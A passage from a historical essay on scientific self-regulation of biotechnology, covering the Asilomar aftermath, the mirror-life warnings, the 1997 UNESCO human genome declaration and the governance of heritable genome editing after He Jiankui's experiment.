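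Local government filled part of the gap. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are based, imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments in 1976 and appointed a board of residents with no stake in the research. The board recommended allowing the work with a few extra safeguards, which the council made law in 1977. The University of Kent workshop report *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) argues that the city's rules gave companies stability and led the biotechnology firm Biogen to build a pilot plant there.

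The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and added more members of the public to the advisory committee. By 1980 a laboratory could copy monkey DNA in *E. coli* under P1 conditions, on an ordinary bench. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had also helped organise Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH refused, but it lowered the containment requirements again in 1982.

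### Compliance and the feared hazards

Nobody has documented a breach of the 1974 halt. The field was small, the halt lasted about seven months, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach.

Researchers occasionally broke the later guidelines. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco who were trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone-marrow cells of two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding in response.

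The epidemic that people feared in 1975 did not happen. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists tested one of the worst cases by giving mice *E. coli* that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice. Mice that ate or were injected with bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Laboratory workers have since become infected with engineered vaccinia virus, but the ordinary virus would have infected them too.

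The Asilomar participants overestimated the danger of putting random genes into a weakened gut bacterium, but they were right that a routine experiment could accidentally make a germ deadlier. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice. The altered virus killed mice that were normally resistant, and even some vaccinated ones. It stayed in the laboratory and does not infect people.

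### What the organisers left out

The conference dealt only with laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner criticised the organisers for excluding human genetic intervention and possible abuses, and for dealing with "the means, not the ends", as quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. According to Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications. Kennedy said that year that scientists had been making public policy in private.

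Berg replied in later essays that time was short and that uses in people were still speculative. One of the conference's five subject areas did cover ethical and legal concerns, though its best-known talks were about liability for accidents. The organisers could also point to the journalists who attended and later reported the debate.

The usual explanation for why the Asilomar conference left out biological weapons is that states seemed to have settled the matter already. The Biological Weapons Convention had opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was already building a large secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

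The narrow agenda probably helped. Participants nearly failed to agree on laboratory precautions and would have had little chance of also agreeing on human genetic engineering in the same four days. The NIH could also turn a containment table into grant conditions straight away. Keeping the public out is harder to defend, since the Cambridge residents mastered the technical questions within months and reached much the same answer as the scientists.

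### The fiftieth anniversary

The conference became a model for scientists in other fields, including the AI researchers who agreed a set of principles at the same site in 2017. In February 2025 about 300 people met there for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. One organiser told Michigan Public (2025) that they had deliberately brought in younger participants from around the world. This time the agenda included biological weapons and AI.

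The 1975 meeting ended with one text, while the 2025 summit began three months of drafting that produced 27 "entreaties", or calls for action. Rice University reports that each needed endorsements from at least 10% of attendees, so around 30 people were enough to approve an entreaty. This allowed more views to be included, but it gave officials no agreed position from the biologists. No agency had promised to turn the results into rules.

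### Mirror life

One of the entreaties concerned "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but natural organisms use almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

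Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria mostly work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) therefore warns that mirror bacteria might escape all three, infecting people, animals and plants and spreading like an invasive species. Mirror bacteria might also make useful drugs, since the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, but the WHO thinks chemists could make enough of those molecules without the bacteria. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that creating such an organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

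In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal, much as Berg had put off his SV40 experiment. Unlike the scientists at Asilomar, they opposed creating the organisms even with built-in biological safeguards. Evans (2025) finds the call unusually unequivocal compared with earlier ones, such as those to halt heritable genome editing. It was also easier to follow than the 1974 moratorium, because nobody can yet make a mirror cell, whereas biologists in 1974 gave up experiments they could already do.

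The science is less settled than the call suggests. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but weaker evidence that the bacteria could evade the immune system. Researchers also disagree about how far the work should go. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Some scientists think no one should build one, while others would allow it outside living cells.

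Expert bodies within the UN system have taken up the warning. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief, *Mirror Life*, in March 2026, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Its summary calls for measures such as a global forum to define red lines before anyone can build a mirror organism. Outside the UN, NTI, an American security group, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly said that such organisms should never be created, but neither their statement nor those of the UN bodies are binding on states.

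The United States has gone furthest. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that makes biological agents more dangerous in defined ways, and a footnote includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in this category. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. The policy does not cite the scientists' article, but it came within two years of their warning, so the article probably influenced it.

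The rest of the policy is more contentious. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, in an article republished by Huxiu as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

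The policy relies on federal funding for enforcement, as the NIH guidelines did in 1976, so a company that takes no federal money could legally try to build a mirror cell. The government acknowledges in another footnote that stopping all such research would need new legislation. Purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, also remains allowed unless it involves countries, institutions or people that the government lists as being of concern.

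## The human genome: from expert statements to a UN declaration, 1990–1998

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in human cells, formally began in 1990 and took 13 years. The Asilomar organisers had left human genetics off their agenda, but the project made the subject hard to avoid. In 1998 the UN General Assembly endorsed a declaration on human genetics. A committee of independent experts wrote most of the text, and governments then rewrote the parts on ownership, cloning and their own duties.

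In 1990 states had few common rules on human genetics and no worldwide agreement. In 1982 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had called for a right to inherit genes that nobody had artificially changed, but this was only a recommendation. In December 1990 Germany made it a crime to clone people or to alter the DNA they pass on.

### Statements from doctors, lawyers and geneticists

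The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, a federation of medical bodies, held a conference in Tokyo and Inuyama in July 1990. The World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, co-sponsored it, according to Human Genome News' *Genetics, Ethics, and Human Values* (1990). The participants concluded that mapping the genome raised no inherent ethical problems. They were more concerned about genetic tests, and wanted doctors to keep the results confidential "at all costs" (text printed in Human Genome News, 1990).

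The Inuyama declaration says that doctors should assess gene therapy on somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, like any other new treatment and reserve it for serious conditions, because the changes affect only the patient. Changes to germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, can pass to the patient's descendants. The declaration does not rule these out, but it calls for further discussion and very good evidence of safety first. Less than two months later, American doctors gave a four-year-old girl with an immune disorder the first approved gene therapy, using her own blood cells.

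In *Ethical and Legal Aspects*, Santiago Grisolía, a Spanish biochemist who organised genome workshops in Valencia, reprints a similar declaration from one of them. Its signatories accepted somatic therapy but thought germ-line therapy "does not command ethical consensus".

Lawyers joined the scientists in larger numbers at the Bilbao conference on 24–26 May 1993. Kirby (1993), in *Legal Aspects of the Human Genome Project*, lists sessions on patents, insurance, criminal responsibility and employment, and notes that James Watson attended. The *Declaración de Bilbao* (1994) records that a small group of chairs and organisers wrote the conference's declaration the day before the closing session, read it out on 26 May, and regarded it as provisional.

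That November, several of the Bilbao participants defended the declaration before the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in Rome. According to the transcript, *General Discussion and Conclusions* (1995), the declaration's eighth conclusion called for international agreements, harmonised national laws and supranational control. Carlos Romeo-Casabona, a Spanish law professor, explained that its drafters wanted to prevent "genetic havens", countries that would attract research by leaving it unregulated. Grisolía called the declaration "really just a declaration of good intentions". He suggested that UNESCO take the lead, but warned that UNESCO's text might be no more than another such declaration.

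The geneticists' own association, the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), issued its statement in March 1996. Bartha Maria Knoppers, a Canadian law professor, chaired the committee that wrote it. HUGO's *Statement on the Principled Conduct of Genetics Research* (1996) rests on four principles:

- The human genome is part of the common heritage of humanity.
- Researchers should adhere to international human rights norms.
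- They should respect participants' values, traditions, culture and integrity.
- They should accept and uphold human dignity and freedom.

HUGO made ten recommendations, on subjects such as competence, consultation, consent and confidentiality. The most unusual were that researchers should consult a population before recruiting anyone from it, and that a family or community could give consent, as well as an individual. HUGO had in mind a recent controversy over a separate project that planned to sample DNA from populations around the world. Some indigenous groups feared that outsiders would profit from their blood. In 1995 the US government obtained a patent on a cell line from a man of the Hagahai people in Papua New Guinea, and gave it up the following year after protests.

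HUGO could not enforce its statement, and much of it restated what ethics committees already expected of researchers. HUGO returned to the question of profit in 2000, when its ethics committee recommended that companies give 1–3% of their annual net profit to health care or humanitarian work, but no government made this a legal duty.

### UNESCO's committee

UNESCO had followed genetics since the early 1970s, when it was mainly concerned with the loss of diversity in plants, according to Shapiro's *UNESCOs International Bioethics Committee and the Declaration on the Human Genome*. Its interest in human genes grew after the US National Institutes of Health applied in 1991 and 1992 for patents on thousands of gene fragments whose function nobody knew.

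*The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (Mayor, 2003) is an account by Federico Mayor, a biochemist and former Spanish education minister who headed UNESCO when the declaration was drafted. In 1991 the French biologist François Gros told him about a campaign by genome scientists to share gene sequences freely. They held a public session on it in October 1992. After talks with HUGO, Mayor set up an International Bioethics Committee to draft a declaration, with Noëlle Lenoir, a judge on France's Constitutional Council, as chair.

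This committee's members were scientists, lawyers and philosophers who served as individuals, so it acted as a professional body in the sense used here. But the head of an intergovernmental organisation had appointed them, and in November 1993 UNESCO's member states asked for the work to continue. The committee therefore had an official route for its draft to reach governments, which the Institut de Droit International had lacked in its work on space.

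Knoppers, the Japan-based bioethicist Darryl Macer and Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who had written up the Bilbao conference, all served on both HUGO's committee and UNESCO's, and could have taken ideas in either direction. UNESCO had published the phrase "common heritage" a year before HUGO did, so UNESCO cannot have taken it from HUGO's statement. Knoppers had written a study called *Human Dignity and Genetic Heritage* for a Canadian law commission in 1991, and the idea was probably common among lawyers in the field by then.

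### From the first outline to the adopted text

The drafting fell to a legal commission within the committee, under Héctor Gros Espiell, a former foreign minister of Uruguay. The dated versions make it possible to see who changed what:

1. UNESCO's *Revised Outline of a Declaration on the Protection of the Human Genome* (1995), dated 7 March, went out with a questionnaire for outside comments.
2. The committee discussed a second version in September 1995. The text from UNESCO (1996) that a genetics website posted that February is this version and not a new draft.
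3. UNESCO's *Preliminary Draft of a Universal Declaration on the Human Genome* (1995) followed in March 1996, despite the year printed on it. In October 1996, Times Higher Education reported that the full committee had adopted a draft.
4. The legal commission approved its last version on 17 December 1996. The copy published as UNESCO's *Revised Preliminary Draft of A Universal Declaration On The Human Genome* (1997) is dated 20 December.
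5. Government experts met in Paris in July 1997 to negotiate the text.
6. UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted the result unanimously on 11 November 1997. UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) has 25 articles.

| Subject | First outline, March 1995 | Last expert draft, December 1996 | Declaration, November 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
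| The genome as heritage | "Fundamental component of the common heritage of humanity" | "Common heritage of humanity" | Heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" |
| States' duties | "Shall" | "Shall", in ten articles | "Should", in ten articles |
| UNESCO's committee | Ensures implementation | Spreads the principles and gives advice | Spreads the principles and advises, including on germ-line changes |
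| Cloning | No rule | No rule | Reproductive cloning "shall not be permitted" |
| Money | No rule | No rule | No financial gain from the genome "in its natural state" |
| Research on people who cannot consent | A representative consents | A representative consents, in the person's best interest | Detailed limits on risk and purpose |
| War | No rule | States must ensure that results cannot be used for war | States should seek to ensure that results are used peacefully |

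The adopted text keeps much of the experts' work, including their rules on consent, confidentiality, discrimination and compensation. It also keeps the 1995 outline's odd statement that the genome "contains potentialities that are expressed differently" depending on a person's environment. This overlap is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the space case, but it is less surprising because UNESCO had commissioned the draft for this purpose.

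The experts weakened some passages before governments saw them. In the 1995 draft, the bioethics committee was to ensure that the declaration was implemented, and in the March 1996 draft it was to monitor compliance. By December it had only to help spread the principles and give advice. The legal commission also dropped the aim of protecting the "integrity of the human species", a phrase that could have supported a complete ban on inherited genetic changes. The commission may have expected governments to reject both that phrase and the stronger role for the committee.

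Governments then changed "shall" to "should" in every article that sets out what states are to do, but kept "shall" in most of the rules protecting individuals. They were stricter than the experts on at least one point, consent. The December draft had let national laws set aside consent for reasons of public safety, including the prevention and punishment of crime. Grisolía had raised this danger in 1993, after hearing that Britain planned to store the DNA of convicted offenders. The adopted text allows exceptions to consent only for "compelling reasons" and within the limits of international human rights law.

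### Why the heritage became symbolic

"Common heritage" already had a legal meaning. Under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind. No state may own it, an international authority controls mining there, and states are to share the benefits. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies the same idea to the Moon. Applied literally to DNA, the seabed rules would have required a company to get a licence from an international body before developing a test from a human gene, and to share its profits.

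UNESCO also used the phrase more loosely. Its 1966 declaration on culture describes all cultures as part of humanity's common heritage, and its 1972 convention covers famous sites that still belong to the country where they stand. The explanatory note to the 1995 outline mentions both the seabed and the cultural texts. It says the aim was to stress humanity's responsibilities, and acknowledges that the question of gene patents remained open. The experts therefore seem to have meant something closer to a historic monument than to the seabed, but a court or government could have read the phrase either way.

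Governments on both sides of the patent debate had reasons to dislike the stronger meaning. Countries with biotechnology companies did not want an argument against patents. Poorer countries worried that if human DNA were common property, a foreign laboratory might claim free access to the blood of people like the Hagahai. This worry came from their experience with seeds. In 1983 governments had described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be freely available, and many developing countries came to think that this let foreign companies take their plants without paying. In 1992 the Convention on Biological Diversity instead recognised each state's rights over its own genetic resources.

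The adopted version avoids both problems because a heritage "in a symbolic sense" creates no authority, profit-sharing or right of access. It also has very little legal effect.

One reply to UNESCO's questionnaire pointed out a more basic difficulty with the phrase. *HGP*, a critique subtitled "The Holy Genome Project?", asked whether "the human genome" meant the Human Genome Project's data or the whole human gene pool, and in what sense it was in danger. Every person's DNA is slightly different, so there is no single object to inherit or protect. Neither the drafts nor the declaration defines the term. The heritage principle is still disputed, and *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) describes the international regulation of genome research as unsettled.

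Article 4, which bars financial gain from the human genome "in its natural state", had little more effect on patents than the heritage clause. Patent offices held that a gene isolated in a laboratory was no longer in that state, and the EU wrote this distinction into a directive in July 1998. A 2005 count in *Science* found that US patents covered nearly 20% of human genes. The US Supreme Court ended patents on isolated natural DNA in 2013, but it based its ruling on US patent law, not on the declaration.

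The scientists who ran the sequencing laboratories did more to keep the genome free. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, they agreed to publish new sequences within about 24 hours. The main funders made rapid release a condition of their grants. Once a sequence was public, it was much harder to patent. As with the Asilomar rules, the agreement worked because a few funders paid for most of the research.

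### Dolly and the cloning clause

The experts' December 1996 draft contains no rule on cloning. Scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had already cloned Dolly the sheep from a cell of an adult ewe. She was five months old by then, but they did not announce the result until February 1997. Until the announcement, most biologists had thought it impossible to clone an adult mammal.

Governments reacted within months. In May 1997 the World Health Organization's member states declared cloning people ethically unacceptable, and in June the G8 leaders called for national bans. Article 11 of the declaration that UNESCO adopted in November gives "reproductive cloning of human beings" as an example of a practice contrary to human dignity. The clause was therefore a response to a laboratory result and to political alarm, and it would almost certainly have appeared in some UN text even without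 the bioethics committee.

The word "reproductive" made agreement possible because it left out the cloning of embryos for research, which some countries wanted to allow and others regarded as worse than cloning to produce a child. That disagreement returned in 2001, when France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. The United States and others insisted on banning both kinds of cloning, and the talks failed. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

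Many countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. UNESCO probably deserves little credit for this. Most attempts to clone animals fail, and the offspring often have defects, so few doctors would have tried to clone a person anyway.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

European governments were writing a binding treaty at the same time. The Council of Europe opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997. A committee of government-appointed specialists drafted it over several years. The treaty covers consent, genetic testing, research and organ donation.

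Parts of the Oviedo convention reappear in the UNESCO declaration. Under Article 21 of the convention, the human body and its parts "shall not, as such, give rise to financial gain". UNESCO's Article 4 applies almost the same words to the genome. The passages on research that does not benefit a person who cannot consent are even closer. Both texts limit such research to "minimal risk" and "minimal burden" and mention benefits to other people "in the same age category". None of these unusual phrases appears in UNESCO's December 1996 draft. The convention was public before the government experts met in July, and they, or the diplomats who followed them, probably took the wording from it.

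The evidence that HUGO influenced another late addition, the Article 5 right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic test, is weaker. HUGO had recommended respecting that choice in 1996, and the December draft did not include it. But the Oviedo convention also protects the choice, and it is the more likely source because the drafters had borrowed from it elsewhere.

The treaty restricts inherited changes much more than UNESCO's text does. Its Article 13 prohibits any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. Germ-line interventions appear only in Article 24 of UNESCO's text, as an example of practices that "could be contrary to human dignity" and on which the bioethics committee should give advice.

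About 30 states have joined the Oviedo convention. Germany never signed, mainly because many Germans thought the rules on research with people unable to consent were too permissive. Britain also stayed out, partly because the convention prohibits creating embryos for research, which British law allows. The convention has still had some effect in countries that have not joined. The European Court of Human Rights referred to it in a 2004 case against Britain about a hospital that had treated a child against his mother's wishes.

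### Endorsement and national effect

On France's initiative, the UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration without a vote on 9 December 1998, the day before the fiftieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The endorsement mattered because the United States, which did the most genome research and granted the most gene patents, had no vote on the text in Paris. It had left UNESCO in 1984 and did not return until 2003.

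UNESCO followed up the declaration more actively than is usual for a non-binding text. In 1999 its General Conference approved guidelines for implementation, which propose translations, teaching programmes, national ethics committees and exchanges between those committees. A new committee of government representatives was to work alongside the independent experts. But the guidelines contain no procedure for complaints and no penalty for states that do nothing.

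There is little evidence that the declaration affected national law. In 2000, Japan adopted "Fundamental Principles" for genome research to ensure that the work proceeds "without violating human dignity or human rights". One collection reprints them under the heading *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*. The connection is plausible, but Japan was also responding to domestic concern about hospitals that had tested patients' DNA without their consent.

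The political scientist Adèle Langlois studied how UNESCO's bioethics declarations, including the 1997 text and two later ones, were applied in practice. For *Negotiating Bioethics* (2013) she interviewed officials, geneticists and ethicists in Kenya, South Africa, France and Britain. She found that the declarations had little influence in the two African countries. Many of the people who would have had to apply them scarcely knew them, and ethics committees relied more on national guidelines and foreign funders' rules. Langlois also argued that universal principles need to be adapted to local conditions before they become useful. Two countries cannot represent the whole world, but Kenya and South Africa are among the better-equipped in Africa, so the result is unlikely to be much better in poorer ones.

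### The case for a text that binds nobody

Those who preferred a declaration had some good arguments. A treaty can take years to come into force, and the Oviedo convention shows how one unacceptable clause can keep a major research country out. A declaration can win every government's support at once, and UNESCO could hope that a treaty would follow, as treaties had after the 1948 declaration on human rights and the 1963 declaration on outer space.

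Critics complained that agreement was easy because the text was vague. It uses the term "human dignity" throughout but never defines it. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *BMJ* in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it adds nothing to respect for people and their choices. Her argument is too sweeping for the 1997 text, which also uses dignity to support a rule against reducing people to their genes. It is a fairer criticism of Article 11, which asks states to identify practices "contrary to human dignity" but offers only one example as guidance.

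The drafting was also fast at the end, because UNESCO wanted to finish in time for the 1998 anniversary. Government experts had one meeting to negotiate the text, and less than nine months passed between the announcement of Dolly and the adoption of a worldwide rule on cloning. The experts who wrote the earlier drafts had taken almost four years and published several versions for comment, so the criticism of haste applies mostly to what governments added.

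Participation was unequal throughout. Anyone could answer the 1995 questionnaire, but the people with the time and expertise were mostly in rich countries. In Mayor's own account, French scientists, a French judge and the French government played the leading parts. He thought universities in poorer countries, which could not afford to sequence the genome, could at least take part in the debate. Their governments did have a vote on the final text. It contains several articles on sharing knowledge and benefits with developing countries, but these are among the articles where "shall" became "should".

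No worldwide treaty has followed the 1997 declaration. By the time scientists could edit the DNA of human embryos, the Oviedo convention contained the only binding international ban on inherited genetic changes.

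## Heritable genome editing: academies against a determined scientist

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo and using it to start a pregnancy. Unlike somatic gene therapy, it can affect the child's descendants too. Scientists also edit embryos for research but discard them within days, so nobody inherits those changes.

Heritable genome editing became a realistic prospect in 2012, when Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a defence system found in bacteria, to cut DNA at a chosen spot. The cell repairs the cut, and scientists can try to steer the repair by supplying a template. In March 2015, amid rumours that somebody had already edited human embryos, Doudna and a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the Asilomar organisers, urged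 scientists not to attempt heritable editing in patients. A month later Junjiu Huang's team in Guangzhou reported the first experiment on human embryos, using ones that could not have become babies. Few of the embryos took up the intended change. The team also found cuts in the wrong places and embryos that mixed edited and unedited cells, a problem known as mosaicism.

Many states had already banned the practice. Motoko Araki and Tetsuya Ishii of Hokkaido University reported in 2014 that 29 of the 39 countries they examined prohibited changes to the human germ line for reproduction. Twenty-five did so through legislation, and the other four, including China and Japan, through guidelines.

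### The conditions of December 2015

The US National Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held an international summit in Washington from 1 to 3 December 2015. The Chinese academy is a state institution, so it is a borderline case of a professional body. Baltimore chaired the 12-member organising committee, which wrote the closing statement.

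The text, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), calls any clinical use of germline editing irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions are met:

- Scientists have resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, after weighing risks, potential benefits and alternatives.
- There is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Any use would also need proper regulatory oversight. The organisers said that no proposed use met these criteria, and that researchers should not start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. They wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis" and asked the four academies to set up a permanent international forum. They acknowledged that each nation had authority to regulate within its own borders.

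The second condition went well beyond anything the Asilomar scientists had required in 1975. It was hard to apply because the organisers did not say which society had to agree or who would decide that it had. But a single laboratory could not claim to have met the condition as long as people took it seriously.

Two weeks later the US Congress passed a spending bill with a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that involves a pregnancy with edited embryos. A House committee had drafted the clause that summer, so it did not come from the summit. It expires with each spending law, and Congress has renewed it every year since.

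### A more permissive report

In February 2017, a committee of 22 experts convened by the two US academies went into more detail in its report, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed*. The committee thought heritable editing was "not ready to be tried in humans", but added that "caution does not mean prohibition", and set out seven criteria for future trials. It dropped the requirement for a broad societal consensus and asked instead for continued reassessment with public input.

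The Canadian philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had helped organise the 2015 summit, objected within days. In *Human Germline Genome Editing* (2017), she asked how the US academies had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in 14 months. *The trust game*, an article written after the Chinese births, describes the change as one "from forbidden until criteria are met, to permitted if criteria are met". The two phrases are logically equivalent. The more important change was in the criteria, because a determined researcher could claim to have met the new ones without asking anybody else.

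### He Jiankui's reading of the report

He Jiankui (He is the family name) was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), published in *Science*, reconstructs his gene-editing project. Early in 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval to create them.

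He Jiankui applied to the hospital's reviewers three weeks after the American report. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that he told them the US academies had "for the first time" approved editing human embryos to treat serious disease. The academies had no power to approve it, and their committee had said the technique was not ready.

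He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in the embryos of couples in which the man had HIV. News of the project broke on 25 and 26 November 2018, just before the academies' second summit in Hong Kong. Twin girls had been born the month before, and another woman was pregnant. Begley (2019) reports in *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* that He Jiankui claimed at the summit to have followed the American guidelines. The table compares the experiment with the seven criteria.

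| Criterion of 2017 | What He Jiankui did |
|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | The clinic washed the sperm, which already prevents infection from the father |
| A gene that causes, or strongly predisposes to, a serious disease | CCR5 is a normal gene that most people carry |
| Credible data on risks and benefits | Tests on mice, monkeys and discarded embryos, almost all unpublished |
| Rigorous oversight during the trial | Chinese investigators alleged forged documents and evasion of supervision |
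| Follow-up over several generations | A plan to monitor the children until the age of 18 |
| Continuing public input | None, since the project was secret |
| Safeguards against other uses | None; in 2017 He Jiankui was seeking investors for "genetic medical tourism" |

The experiment failed nearly every test, and He Jiankui clearly misread the report. The report may still have helped him. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019) point out in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?* that he also attended several meetings where leading scientists discussed whether germline editing was acceptable.

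He Jiankui's publicist later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known about the project or suspected it. They included a Nobel laureate and some of the scientists who wrote the 2017 report. Several told He Jiankui not to go ahead, or to get proper ethical approval, but none of them made the plan public. At the Hong Kong summit, Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

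A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for illegal medical practice. Since 2003, Chinese rules had forbidden clinics to alter embryos for reproduction, but the rules carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with a broader offence.

### The dispute over a moratorium

The Hong Kong organisers condemned the experiment and repeated that the risks were too great to permit trials. In the same statement, quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they said it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". Critics thought it was an odd time to start planning further experiments.

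In March 2019 Eric Lander, Baylis, Charpentier, Berg and 14 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing. Governments would publicly pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, and established that its own society broadly agreed. Four of the signatories had helped to organise the 2015 summit and two had served on the 2017 committee, so the academies' own experts were divided.

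In their *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework*, the National Academies said they shared the group's concerns and had already described clinical use as irresponsible, but they did not endorse a moratorium. The US National Institutes of Health endorsed one, as did the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian campaign group, though for a different reason. The Center's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* said that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban, whereas Lander had stressed that a moratorium was not the goal.

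Everyone in this dispute agreed that nobody should use the technique yet, but they disagreed about who would end the halt. Under the *Nature* proposal, governments would commit to the halt and would have to lift it openly. The academies relied on scientific judgement about when the technology was ready, which was easier to update but gave governments nothing to enforce.

### The 2020 commission's criteria

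The US academies and the Royal Society formed an international commission to replace the 2017 criteria with more exact ones. Its 18 members came from ten countries and reported in September 2020. Their report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), describes what a responsible first use would require if a country allowed heritable editing, and says that national and international governance must be in place beforehand. The commission did not decide whether any country should allow it.

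The commission limited first uses to cases that meet all four of these criteria:

1. The disease is serious and monogenic, meaning that a fault in a single gene causes it, and it leads to severe illness or early death.
2. The edit changes the faulty sequence to one that is common in the population and known to be harmless.
3. No embryo without the disease goes through editing and transfer, so no child bears the risks without a possible benefit.
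4. The parents have no other way, or hardly any, to have a healthy child who is genetically related to both of them. If some of their embryos would be healthy, the expected share must be 25% or less, and the couple must already have tried at least one cycle of screening embryos without success.

Two diseases illustrate the fourth criterion. Sickle cell disease requires two faulty copies of a gene. If both parents have the disease, every embryo will have it, and the couple would qualify. If both parents are healthy carriers with one faulty copy each, about three quarters of their embryos will be healthy, so they would not qualify, because a clinic can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. Huntington's disease requires only one faulty copy. If each parent has one, about a quarter of their embryos will not have the disease, and the couple would qualify after a failed attempt at screening.

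Very few couples are in this position. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States could benefit. The commission thought India might have up to 200 such couples with beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa possibly thousands with sickle cell disease.

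The commission also found that no existing method was safe enough. A clinic can test only a few cells from an embryo without destroying it. In a mosaic embryo, those cells may have a perfect edit while others do not, and the commission found it "difficult to envision" how anybody could check them all.

The 2020 criteria would have ruled out He Jiankui's experiment at the first step, with much less room for argument than the 2017 criteria. The commission also proposed an international scientific panel to assess the technology, a separate body to consider wider uses, and a way for people to report suspicious research. *Draw clearer red lines around human gene editing* (Cohen, 2018) reports that the heads of the US and Chinese academies had suggested such a reporting mechanism in December 2018. Governments have not set up the panel or the separate body.

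### The World Health Organization and China

The World Health Organization (WHO) convened an expert committee after the births. Its members served as individuals, so it was a professional body with an official sponsor, like the UNESCO committee that drafted the 1997 genome declaration. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist, is the clearest personal link between the academies and an official process, because he sat on the WHO committee, the organising committees of all three genome-editing summits, and the American committee of 2017.

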